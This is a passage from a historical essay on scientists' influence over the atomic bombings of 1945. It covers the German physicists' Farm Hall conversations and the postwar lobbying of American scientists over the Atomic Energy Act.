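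Some of the scientists who built the bomb did affect how the state used it, and they pushed for large cities as targets. A Target Committee of officers and scientists first met on 27 April 1945, mostly under Groves's deputy, Thomas Farrell. They looked for built-up areas at least three miles across that ordinary raids had not burned, and noted that Hiroshima was the largest untouched city outside the bombers' priority list. Their second meeting, on 10 and 11 May, took place in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. The *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) lists four officers and eight scientists as present, including Oppenheimer, John von Neumann and William Penney. The committee put Kyoto at the top of the list. It was an intellectual centre, and they thought its people would better grasp what the weapon meant. They also agreed that any small military target should lie inside a much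 larger area exposed to the blast, in case the crew aimed badly.

Stimson's Interim Committee discussed the use of the bomb on 31 May and 1 June. Its members included Byrnes, as Truman's personal representative, Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, and the scientific administrators Bush, Conant and Karl Compton. On the first day Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. Gosling records that the group discussed this over lunch and rejected it. They preferred to bomb a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", which they thought would have the greatest psychological effect. The next day the committee unanimously recommended using the bomb on such a target as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson discussed the bomb with Truman on 6 June, and the committee confirmed its advice on 21 June.

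| Approach by scientists | Already settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's visit to Byrnes, late May | A list of target cities | The Interim Committee's recommendation |
| Franck Report, 12 June | The recommendation of 1 June | The committee's second look on 21 June, the surrender terms, a warning to Japan, the final list of cities |
| Petition, sent to Groves on 25 July | The strike order, issued the same day | The Potsdam Declaration, published the next day; recalling the order |
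| Petition, in Stimson's office on 1 August | The terms offered to Japan | Recalling the order, or stopping after one bomb |

Of the four attempts, the visit to Byrnes had the best timing, because he was about to join the committee as the president's representative, but Szilárd failed to persuade him. The Franck Report's arguments also got further than its reception suggested. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, sent him a memorandum summarising them on 26 June, so Stimson had them a month before the strike order, even if he never read the report itself.

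According to Burr, that order came about because senior Air Force commanders apparently did not want sole responsibility for using the bomb on cities and asked for written authority. Groves drafted the text, Stimson approved it at Potsdam, and General Thomas Handy signed it. The *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) ordered the bomber group to attack Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about 3 August, as soon as the weather allowed the crew to see the target. The group was to drop more bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready, so nobody had to ask the president before the second one. The Army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop.

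### The case that they could have succeeded

Several senior officials had doubts that a well-placed scientist might have encouraged. On 29 May General Marshall warned John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of such force. Stimson told Truman on 6 June that he did not want the United States to "get the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities". (He also worried that the Air Force would leave no intact city on which the bomb could show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood.)

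Bard went furthest. He had joined in the unanimous recommendation of 1 June, but on 27 June he wrote to Stimson that, ever since learning of the programme, he had felt Japan should have two or three days' warning. *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard* (1945) proposed that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the Potsdam conference. They would explain the Soviet Union's position, give some information about atomic power, and pass on whatever assurances Truman wanted to give about the emperor. Bard suspected that the Japanese government was already looking for an opening. He thought that nobody's estimate of the odds was worth much and that the only way to find out was to try. His plan had much more to offer than the Franck Report to an official whose main concern was ending the war.

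Historians disagree about whether Bard raised this with the president. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did and that Truman said he had already considered a warning thoroughly. Barton Bernstein points out that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. McCloy's part is just as uncertain. He recalled urging Truman on 18 June to let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, to reveal the bomb before using it. In another account, he asked, "Why not use the bomb?"

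Officials were already discussing a warning to Japan. Minutes published by the State Department show that on 26 June the State, War and Navy departments set up a group to draft one, and on 2 July Stimson urged Truman to issue it. The scientists who wanted Japan to be told about the bomb before it was used therefore needed a few more sentences in that document, which was a much smaller request than abandoning the attack.

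The sparing of Kyoto is the best evidence that one person could change the plan. Stimson told Groves on 30 May that he did not want the city bombed. Groves kept trying to put it back on the list, and Stimson kept refusing. *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (Wellerstein, 2023) refutes the popular explanation that he had honeymooned there. At Potsdam on 24 July, Stimson argued that such a wanton act would cause bitterness that might drive Japan towards the Russians after the war, and Truman emphatically agreed. The Franck committee had made a similar argument about other countries' trust in the United States. Such an argument could evidently succeed if the secretary of war made it in person. But Stimson, unlike the scientists, had authority over the target list, and even he changed only which cities would be bombed. Nagasaki was added to the final list only after Kyoto had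 been removed.

Truman's order of 10 August shows that a president could halt the atomic attacks on his own authority. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people "too horrible" and did not like killing "all those kids". Truman might have felt the same before Hiroshima if someone had made him see what the bomb would do. The comparison is imperfect because Japan's first offer to surrender arrived on the same day, so the United States had far less to lose by pausing than it would have appeared to have in July.

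### The case that they could not

None of these officials proposed giving up the bomb. Marshall worried about how the Army would use it, Stimson protected one city, and Bard wanted to give Japan a few days' warning. In Bernstein's reading, Truman and his advisers considered the bomb a legitimate weapon and saw no reason to explore alternatives. They also didn't have to weigh it against other means, because the government planned to bomb Japan, blockade it, bring in the Soviet Union and invade, and would have been glad for any of these to end the war. A scientist who asked for restraint was asking officials to give up one way of ending the war before they knew whether the others would work.

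The scientists also disagreed among themselves. Had the petition reached Truman in July, he would presumably have asked Stimson or Byrnes about it, and either could have shown him the Scientific Panel's endorsement of direct military use. The panel consisted of three Nobel laureates and the director of Los Alamos, whereas many of the petition's signers were junior staff. Truman would have had no way of knowing how little the panel knew about the war. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that "we didn't know beans about the military situation" and that the panel could not tell whether an invasion was inevitable.

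A group of physicists whom Groves distrusted had poor prospects of preventing the bombing when even Stimson, the secretary of war, could not win a concession that might have ended the war sooner. At Potsdam he tried and failed to keep a sentence in the declaration assuring the Japanese that their dynasty would continue. Byrnes and Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, opposed it, and public opinion was on their side. New Rambler Review's *Hiroshima Nagasaki* cites a poll of 1 June 1945 in which nine times as many Americans wanted to fight until Japan was completely beaten as wanted to accept a Japanese peace offer.

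### What Truman understood

Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman probably did not know what he was approving. On this account, Truman never decided to use the bomb in any strong sense. His role was, in Groves's phrase, "one of noninterference", and his only choice before Hiroshima was to spare Kyoto. Stimson had stressed the contrast between Kyoto, a cultural capital, and Hiroshima, which had military installations, and Truman came away mistakenly thinking that he had picked a military base over a city.

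The main evidence is Truman's diary entry of 25 July, in which he wrote that he had told Stimson to use the weapon so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children", and called the target "a purely military one". In support, Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* points out that Stimson's notes on his briefings never record him telling Truman that the bomb would kill civilians, and that a sample announcement Truman received named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target. Early drafts of the radio address Truman gave on 9 August describe Hiroshima as "purely a military base", though fewer than a tenth of the casualties there were military. On the morning of 8 August, after those drafts, Stimson showed him an aerial photograph of the damage, and the address he delivered omitted the word "purely".

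Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, adds that the president did not know a second bomb would be ready within days. By the time he learned that Hiroshima was a city, the attack on Nagasaki was already under way. On this account, the order of 10 August was his first informed decision about the bomb during the war.

If this is right, the failure to reach Truman mattered more than older accounts suggest. The Chicago scientists mostly speculated about Soviet behaviour, on which Truman had other advisers. But Szilárd's draft of 3 July also condemned the bomb as a means of annihilating cities. That description would have been new to Truman, and it contradicted what he wrote in his diary three weeks later. Szilárd cut that sentence, the one most likely to have surprised Truman, from the final version. The petition that sat in Groves's office mentioned cities only as places that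 rival powers might someday destroy.

Other historians have grounds for resisting the argument. Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, knew the same diary entry long before and allowed for a second explanation, that Truman was deceiving himself about the targets. A man who is deceiving himself may not respond to a petition that tells him the truth. Truman also knew that American bombers were burning Japanese cities, because Stimson had complained to him about it on 6 June. It would take an odd lack of curiosity to suppose that the most powerful bomb ever built was meant for something more discriminating. (Wellerstein does think that Truman was incurious about nuclear matters.)

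Whether Truman approved the strike order is also disputed. He did, according to both the history published by OSTI (the Energy Department's scientific information office) and the commentary in Willamette University's *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945). But Wellerstein, interviewed by Thomas (2026) in *Q&A*, said he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman was even shown it. Truman's note "Release when ready, but not sooner than August 2" concerned the public statement that would follow an attack, though it could be mistaken for permission to bomb. He was answering a message catalogued as Stimson (1945), in *Stimson July 30, 1945 Memorandum and Truman's Response, Front of Memorandum*.

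Reviewers have mostly found the Kyoto argument persuasive. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, calls it the book's most original and provocative claim, and Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, considers the case strong. Lauder describes Truman's assent to the target list as "deciding without actually choosing", a phrase adapted from Warner Schilling's work on the hydrogen bomb. The historian Peter Kuznick still holds Truman responsible, and notes that the scientists' warnings reached his closest advisers if not the president himself. Ignorance may explain what Truman did without excusing it, since he could have asked. Wellerstein acknowledges that much of his argument is interpretation. The misunderstanding over Hiroshima seems more likely than not, but the evidence for it consists of a few documents and the absence of others.

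### Whether a demonstration was practical

Even if someone had persuaded Truman to try a demonstration first, it might have failed. The Department of Energy lists four objections that Interim Committee members raised over lunch on 31 May. The bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area, they might shoot down the plane, or the weapon might lose its shock value. Stimson later wrote that nothing would have been more damaging than a warning or demonstration "followed by a dud".

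Two of these objections apply only if the Japanese knew the time and place in advance and the place was in Japan. They don't apply to the Franck Report's proposal of a desert or barren island, or to an unannounced explosion over Japanese territory. The risk of a dud was a more serious objection. The test of 16 July showed that the plutonium design worked on a tower, but not that it would work when dropped from an aircraft, and nobody had tested the uranium design. An unannounced failure would have been less embarrassing, but the Japanese might have recovered the bomb material.

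A demonstration would also have used up half the supply of bombs. Only two would be available by early August, and Groves had estimated that ending the war would take two. More bombs were coming, however, and the strike order was written on that assumption. The invasion of Kyushu was not due until 1 November, so the military could have waited a few weeks for a replacement without delaying it. But more people would have died in the war during the wait, and the advocates of a demonstration seldom tried to estimate how many.

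*Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power, ahead of Hiroshima* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) examines whether either of two possible demonstrations would have impressed anyone. The first is a night explosion over the middle of Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across. It could have spared everything on land, though it might have hit some boats. But the light from a 20-kiloton fireball peaks about a second and a half after detonation and falls to a tenth of its peak by about eight seconds, so few officials would have happened to be looking. Those who were might have been blinded, and by morning there would have been nothing left to inspect.

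A demonstration over the wooded mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have left evidence that ministers could drive out and inspect. People in the capital could have seen the flash, and the explosion would have felled and burned trees over an area about 3 kilometres across. Hiroshima was 700 kilometres from Tokyo and Nagasaki 950, and news of both came through the army. Army investigators reported the effects accurately, but their leaders played them down. They reportedly told the cabinet that the Hiroshima bomb could have been a conventional one, and advised the public that white cloth would protect them from the flash. Von Hippel and Yoshida conclude that destroying a forest near Tokyo might "possibly" have done as much to end the war as destroying the two distant cities.

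Their comparison also weakens the case for a demonstration, though, because leaders who could explain away a destroyed city could surely have explained away a burnt hillside. And bombing a forest would have done little to bring about an agreement on controls, the Franck committee's main purpose. Von Hippel and Yoshida are also doubtful that it would have helped. They think Stalin's paranoia might have produced an arms race anyway, and that a demonstration might not have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the horror of Hiroshima did.

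### What made Japan surrender

The value of a demonstration also depends on how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria within hours, between the two bombings. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who worked in Japanese, Russian and American archives, gives the Soviet attack more weight than the bombs, and von Hippel and Yoshida tend to agree. The attack ended any hope of Soviet mediation, which the Japanese foreign minister had been pursuing since July. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) went further and concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. Many of the Survey's staff had a motive for thinking so, because they wanted an independent air force and credit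 for conventional bombing.

There is good evidence on the other side. In July, American codebreakers read cables in which Japan's foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender, and Frank argues that no Allied government could have accepted the terms the Japanese army wanted. Japan's leaders only narrowly agreed to surrender. Even after two atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion, their first offer came with a condition about the emperor, and junior officers attempted a coup to prevent the surrender. In Stars and Stripes, Wellerstein and Alan Carr, the historian at Los Alamos, agree that the bombings hastened the end of the war but were not solely responsible for it. The bombings and the Soviet invasion came so close together that it is hard to be more precise about their effects.

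If the Soviet attack mattered most in Japan's surrender, the scientists were asking the government to give up very little. That would help to show that they were right, but it wouldn't show that they could have persuaded anyone. In July 1945 Marshall was unsure whether Soviet entry was still necessary, Stimson privately believed that the bomb would be enough, and nobody in Chicago had access to the intercepted cables.

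### What leverage each account leaves

Alperovitz thinks that Truman chose to use the bomb largely with the Soviet Union in mind. On that view the scientists had almost no leverage, because their main argument, that an attack on Japan would shock the Russians, gave Truman no reason to change the policy. Martin Sherwin observes that the Franck committee and Truman's advisers both expected this shock. The committee offered it as a reason for restraint, while Byrnes thought it would be useful.

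Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decision That Launched the Enola Gay* repeats the older account that Truman believed he would have to order an invasion with enormous casualties if he did not use the bomb. To change his mind, someone had to show him another way to end the war, and the scientists had no special knowledge of how to do that. Their best hope would have been an alliance with Bard or McCloy, who had at least the outline of a plan, but secrecy and the chain of command kept the scientists apart from them.

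The scientists had the best chance of changing the outcome if Wellerstein's account is right. If Truman misunderstood the plan he was allowing to proceed, a plain statement of what the bomb would do to a city, delivered to him by mid-July, could have mattered more than any number of signatures on a petition. It might have led him to question Stimson, and perhaps to insist on an explicit warning or a different target. But it probably would not have saved Hiroshima, because Truman, who had been president for only three months, would have had to overrule Stimson, Marshall, Byrnes and the Scientific Panel in the middle of a war.

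The bombing of Nagasaki would have been easier to prevent than that of Hiroshima. The strike order only had to require the president's approval for each bomb after the first, a rule Truman imposed on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed. Most voters in the Chicago poll had favoured a pause after a first display of the weapon, but neither the Franck Report nor Szilárd's petition asked for a pause between bombs.

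## Farm Hall and the German physicists' claim of moral restraint

On the evening of 6 August 1945, ten captured German scientists heard about the bombing of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where British intelligence was holding them. Nine of them had worked on uranium for the German state during the war. That night, one of them suggested that Germany had no atomic bomb because its physicists had not wanted to make one. If he was right, the German physicists had far more leverage than the scientists in Chicago.

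Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and the German project's leading theorist, was the best known of the ten. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was his younger collaborator, and Otto Hahn had discovered fission with Strassmann. Kurt Diebner had run the work for the Army, and Walther Gerlach had administered it in the last part of the war. Paul Harteck, Karl Wirtz, Erich Bagge and Horst Korsching had worked on reactors, heavy water or separating uranium. Max von Laue had done no fission research.

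### What the transcripts are

The British held the ten men from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 and recorded them through hidden microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), explain that the listeners transcribed and translated only the conversations that seemed useful as intelligence. Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, summarised and excerpted these in reports every week or two, and the first copy went to Groves. The public could not read the reports until 1992.

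No one can check the reports against the recordings, because the British re-used the discs. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016), a defence of Heisenberg by his former colleague Gottstein, notes that the German originals are lost. The debate about the physicists' motives therefore depends on short English phrases that a translator chose in a hurry. The transcripts are still much better evidence than the memoirs, because they show what the men said before they had settled on an explanation.

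### The evening of 6 August

Rittner told Hahn the news shortly before dinner. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and needed a good deal of alcohol before he could go down and tell the others. Most of them did not believe it. Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium. When he heard that it had not, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. The BBC's official announcement at nine o'clock ended the doubt.

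The men then asked why Germany had not done the same. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records much of the discussion. Harteck said they could never have employed 56,000 workers. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men in the spring of 1942. He seems to have meant nerve rather than conscience. Bagge later said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have lost their heads.

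Weizsäcker offered a different reason. He believed that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn answered at once that he did not believe this, but was thankful they had failed. But a little later Weizsäcker said that they had all been convinced the bomb could not be finished during the war, and later still that with an earlier start they might have had one in the winter of 1944–45.

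Bagge objected most strongly. He reminded Weizsäcker of a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939 where the physicists Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger had said the work must be done. Weizsäcker replied that half of those present had been against it. Bagge later told Diebner privately that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed. That might be true of Weizsäcker, he said, but not of all of them.

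The men were also thinking about who might judge them. Gerlach warned his colleagues not to say in front of the English officers that they should have tried harder. He also expected people in Germany to treat them as saboteurs, and Wirtz thought a German court's inquiry into the failure would be very dangerous. A story about moral restraint might have helped them with the Allies but harmed them at home, so inventing one was not obviously safe.

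By the next morning Weizsäcker was giving a more flattering account of the German work. He told Laue that history would record that the Germans under Hitler had developed a workable "engine", meaning a reactor, while the Americans and the English had made a "ghastly weapon of war". But no German reactor had ever sustained a chain reaction, and the Met Lab's had done so in December 1942.

### How much uranium a bomb needs

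Before the nine o'clock news, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have enough pure uranium-235. Hahn, puzzled, said that Heisenberg used to tell him a bomb needed 50 kilograms and was now talking about two tons. Later that night Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never calculated the amount, because he never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235. He then tried to calculate it on the spot.

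Heisenberg wanted to find the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He assumed that each fission releases two neutrons, each of which splits another nucleus. To split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in a kilogram, the neutrons must double about 80 times, since 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. He took the average distance between one fission and the next to be 6 centimetres. Neutrons fly off in random directions, so after 80 steps a chain of fissions is only about √80, or nine, steps from its starting point. Nine steps of 6 centimetres make 54 centimetres, which Heisenberg took as the radius of a lump weighing about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a uranium sphere of that size weighs about 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry.

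Heisenberg's arithmetical slip matters less than his mistake in the physics. He sized the lump to hold a whole chain of 80 fissions. But a bomb can lose many of its neutrons through the surface, as long as those that remain split more nuclei than the generation before. If each fission releases two neutrons, nearly half can escape and the reaction will still grow. The radius therefore has to be very roughly one step rather than nine, and because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the lump needs far less material. The British estimate of 1941, about 11 kilograms according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), was too low but much closer.

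On 14 August Heisenberg presented a far better theory in a lecture to his fellow prisoners. Gottstein calls it correct, but the historian Mark Walker judges in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that the calculation, though improved, still did not give an accurate estimate.

It would be easy to conclude that Heisenberg's error saved the world from a German bomb. But he, or people close to him, had given much smaller figures during the war, most of which Gottstein collects:

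| When | Who received the estimate | Uranium-235 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1942 | Army Ordnance, in an unsigned report that may draw on Heisenberg | 10 to 100 kg |
| About 1942 | Manfred von Ardenne, who ran a private laboratory | A few kilograms |
| June 1942 | Field Marshal Erhard Milch | A bomb "about the size of a pineapple" |
| During the war | Hahn, as he recalled it at Farm Hall | 50 kg |
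| 6 August 1945, before the 9 p.m. news | The other prisoners | About two tons |
| 6 August 1945, late evening | Hahn | "About a ton" (really 13) |

The officials who decided the project's future in 1942 had figures of about the right size. The two-ton estimate shows that Heisenberg had never studied the bomb seriously, but it probably did not influence their decision.

Some writers have suggested that Heisenberg understood the physics all along and hid this at Farm Hall, in one version because he hoped to bargain with the knowledge. Bernstein and Cassidy find it absurd that he would have kept pretending when alone with Hahn, and even Gottstein thinks it likelier that he had simply forgotten the earlier estimates. The Los Alamos physicist Hans Bethe, in a passage that *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes, took a view more favourable to Heisenberg. He argued that the first muddled explanation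 and the later lecture together prove that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb and could have found the answer "if he had tried". His argument is persuasive about what Heisenberg did, but it doesn't explain why he did not try.

### From Farm Hall into print

The prisoners quickly formed a shared account. On 7 August Laue wrote to his son that no physicist had seriously considered asking for resources on the American scale. He added that the work had aimed at a reactor, partly because nobody expected a bomb soon and partly because "basically none of us" wanted to give Hitler such a weapon. Heisenberg and Gerlach then drafted a statement, which all ten prisoners signed after some difficulty. According to Walker, it said that Germany had not appeared to have the technical means to make a bomb. The key passage did not mention conscience. Bagge noted in his diary that not everyone fully supported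 even this account.

In a 1959 letter to the publisher Paul Rosbaud, Laue recalled that during these discussions at table the group had developed a *Lesart*, or version, in which the German physicists had not wanted the bomb, either because it could not be ready in time or because they did not want it at all. By his account, Weizsäcker led the discussion, Heisenberg mostly kept silent, and Laue heard no one mention an ethical point of view. Critics of the physicists often cite this letter, but it is hard to reconcile with the one Laue had sent his son fourteen years earlier, which contains the moral claim. He may have meant that his colleagues never discussed ethics at any length.

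The claim reached a wide public through the journalist Robert Jungk, whose *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* appeared in German in 1956. Jungk had interviewed Heisenberg and Weizsäcker. According to Gottstein, they told him they had been relieved to find a bomb so difficult to build, and he presented this relief as a secret plan to keep the bomb from Hitler. Heisenberg praised the book, but in the first of the *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, dated November 1956, he denied having been in any resistance and said he felt ashamed before the men who had died for trying to kill Hitler in July 1944. Jungk left out that denial when he printed an extract from Heisenberg's letters in the Danish edition. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), published after the transcripts had come out, Thomas Powers revived the argument that the restraint had been deliberate.

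### What Heisenberg told Bohr

Heisenberg's supporters also rely on his visit to Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. In his second letter to Jungk, in January 1957, Heisenberg wrote that he had asked whether physicists everywhere might agree not to attempt atomic bombs, and that Bohr had thought it hopeless to influence what each country did. He warned that his memory might be deceiving him. He also conceded that such an agreement would have favoured Hitler, since the Americans had much better prospects of making a bomb.

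Bohr read the extract in the Danish edition and drafted a reply that he never sent. His family released it in February 2002 with ten related documents. It is available as *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, though Bohr cannot have written it before 1957. In it, he wrote that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that, under Heisenberg's leadership, "everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". Bohr remembered listening without speaking, and both visitors, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, saying that Germany would win and that the Danes were foolish to refuse cooperation. *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (Physics Today, 2002) quotes another draft, in which Heisenberg remarks how fortunate it would be for German science after the victory if atomic weapons had decided the war.

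Gottstein tries to reconcile the two men's accounts. He says that Heisenberg had to speak in hints, because he was revealing a state secret, and that Bohr broke off the conversation before Heisenberg could ask about an agreement. That would explain why Bohr did not remember the question. But it contradicts the letter of January 1957, in which Heisenberg says that he did ask and that Bohr answered.

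Bohr's drafts are also inconclusive. The Niels Bohr Archive, in *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, advises caution because he wrote them at least sixteen years after the meeting and repeatedly got its date wrong. They do show that Bohr came away unaware of the approach about restraint that Heisenberg supposedly made. The approach could hardly have worked in any case. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's book in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, thinks the Allies would probably have taken a message about German restraint for disinformation and worked harder.

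### Why Germany did not build a bomb

The physicists' early behaviour does not look like refusal. In April 1939, according to The New York Review of Books, Harteck and others alerted the German Army, unasked, to a possible uranium explosive. In 1940 Weizsäcker suggested to the Army that element 93, which forms in a reactor, could serve as bomb material. Element 93 decays too fast for that, but it decays into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. It is hard to see why he would have volunteered the idea if he objected to the bomb on principle.

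The Army lost interest for its own reasons. In December 1941, with the invasion of Russia going badly, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army's February 1942 review of the uranium work was hopeful about plutonium but concluded that nobody could yet reliably assess the prospects of an explosive. The Army then handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council.

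When military interest ended, the scientists began to promote their work rather than welcome the change, as Walker's chapter *Selling Uranium* describes. They now risked losing their exemptions from service at the front. They didn't promise bombs, but they stressed how powerful such weapons would be and warned that the Americans were apparently working on them. In June 1942 they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Speer backed a reactor project instead. By one estimate, the whole wartime budget for nuclear research was 10 million marks, compared with about 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

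Restraint may explain what the physicists left undone. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that the German bomb project never started, and so cannot be said to have failed. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, took only a few days to set out how a uranium bomb could work. Nobody in Germany wrote anything comparable, although several people there were capable of it. Heisenberg also helped to block a plan to bring Bohr's cyclotron to Germany, where chemists could have used this particle accelerator to make and study the first traces of plutonium. Popp and colleagues wonder whether physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime, but conclude that we will never know.

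Popp and colleagues disagree sharply with Walker, who holds that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his view, the German state never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required, but the scientists did all they could with the means they had. Popp and colleagues reply that people doing all they could would not have ignored the physics of the explosion for years, and that the leading physicists found time to publish on cosmic rays. This is a good objection, but it shows only that the scientists were not in a hurry, which could be because they thought a weapon was many years away.

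The Army's judgement that a bomb would come too late is enough to explain what happened in 1942. The physicists shared that judgement, and it was correct. Some of them may well have been glad that a bomb was impractical, as Heisenberg said on the night of Hiroshima that he had been "at the bottom of my heart", but that would not mean they had prevented one.

### The power to say what is feasible

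Heisenberg gave the clearest account of the physicists' leverage in a letter to Jungk. If the bomb had been impossible, he wrote, the question would not have arisen, and if it had been easy, they could not have stopped it. Because it was possible but very hard, they could truthfully tell officials either that it would probably play no part in the war or that an extreme effort might just produce it. He wrote that this gave them "a decisive amount of influence".

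The argument is sound in principle, because officials could not judge the physics themselves and much the same facts had helped to launch the American programme. But by 1942 the German physicists probably had little influence. Popp and colleagues think that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that it might have built a few plutonium bombs only if a large, well-organised project had begun by about the middle of 1940. The physicists might have changed the outcome only through an enthusiastic report from Heisenberg that summer. Even that might have failed, because Germany had just defeated France and its leaders saw no need for a new weapon.

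It is hard to tell from a feasibility report what its author wanted. A physicist who thought the bomb would take too long would have written nearly the same thing to Speer as one who was trying to prevent it. Private papers from the time are more useful than anything said at Farm Hall, and they offer little support for a hidden moral plan. In October 1941, weeks after seeing Bohr, Heisenberg wrote to a friend that large-scale destruction with atomic energy was a fantasy, except perhaps in the distant future. Restraint is much easier to verify when scientists announce it beforehand. Hahn, Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and others did so in 1957, when they publicly refused to work on nuclear weapons for West Germany, but under Hitler they could have been killed for such an announcement.

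## The atomic scientists' movement and the fight over the law, 1945 to 1947

After Hiroshima, American scientists could talk about the bomb in public, and many began lobbying Congress. Within a year they had helped defeat one bill on atomic energy and shape another that became law. They did not achieve their main goal, international control.

### From local groups to a federation

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations soon after the bombings. They kept quiet for two months because the War Department had asked them, as Szilárd put it, to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass a bill sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, which the War Department had helped to draft. Szilárd brought copies to Chicago about six days later, and the local group met that evening. *The Natural Business of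 a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes what came next, relying mostly on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history. By 15 October, several scientists were working out of a Washington hotel. By the end of the month, delegates from all the major laboratories had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists, and from early 1946 it coordinated new groups at universities across the country.

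The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a small office with one secretary. Of the 23 delegates there in November, only six were 35 or older. A Federation witness told senators in January that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported its position. Harold Urey and Edward Condon were among its better-known leaders, but the men who had advised the government during the war stayed out. The scientists were always short of money and often appealed for it by letter and telegram. In 1946 Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which existed to raise funds for the movement.

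The Army had made organising easier by collecting many physicists at a few sites. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes telegrams and telephone calls between the laboratories, and an agreement to send representatives to meet senators three times a week. The scientists also gave lectures, wrote for newspapers and magazines, and published a book, *One World or None*. The Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which later printed the censored Franck Report. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, supported civilian control.

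The atomic scientists' slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control". The Franck Report had already argued that the American monopoly could not last and that safety depended on an international agreement. "No defense" meant that nothing could reliably stop an atomic attack, so a country could not protect itself by arming. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some of the scientists were alarmed enough to talk of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

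### What the two bills would have done

The May-Johnson bill would have set up a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy. Critics feared that the commissioners would leave most decisions to these two, and that one would come from the Army and the other from the Navy. In December Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that met nearly all the critics' objections. Congress eventually passed McMahon's bill, with large changes.

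| | May-Johnson, October 1945 | McMahon, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Part-time commission; full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time civilian commissioners | Five full-time commissioners and a general manager |
| Military role | Officers neither required nor barred as administrator or deputy | No liaison body | Military Liaison Committee; an officer heads the weapons division |
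| Secrecy | Commission may ban any information at its source | Basic science free; commission controls release of other new findings | Data on weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power secret unless the commission releases them |
| Heaviest penalty | 30 years and $300,000 for intent to endanger US interests | No more than under the existing Espionage Act | Death or life imprisonment for intent to injure the United States |
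| Future treaties | No provision | Override the law | Override the law |

The May-Johnson bill would have punished an ordinary breach of security with ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Drueding and Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, though Garisto gives the fine as $10,000. The commission would also have had power over any research involving nuclear fission or transmutation, however small the scale.

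The scientists disliked the bill's tone as much as its clauses. The bill barely mentioned peaceful uses of atomic energy and made no allowance for an international agreement. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought a foreign scientist reading it would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country.

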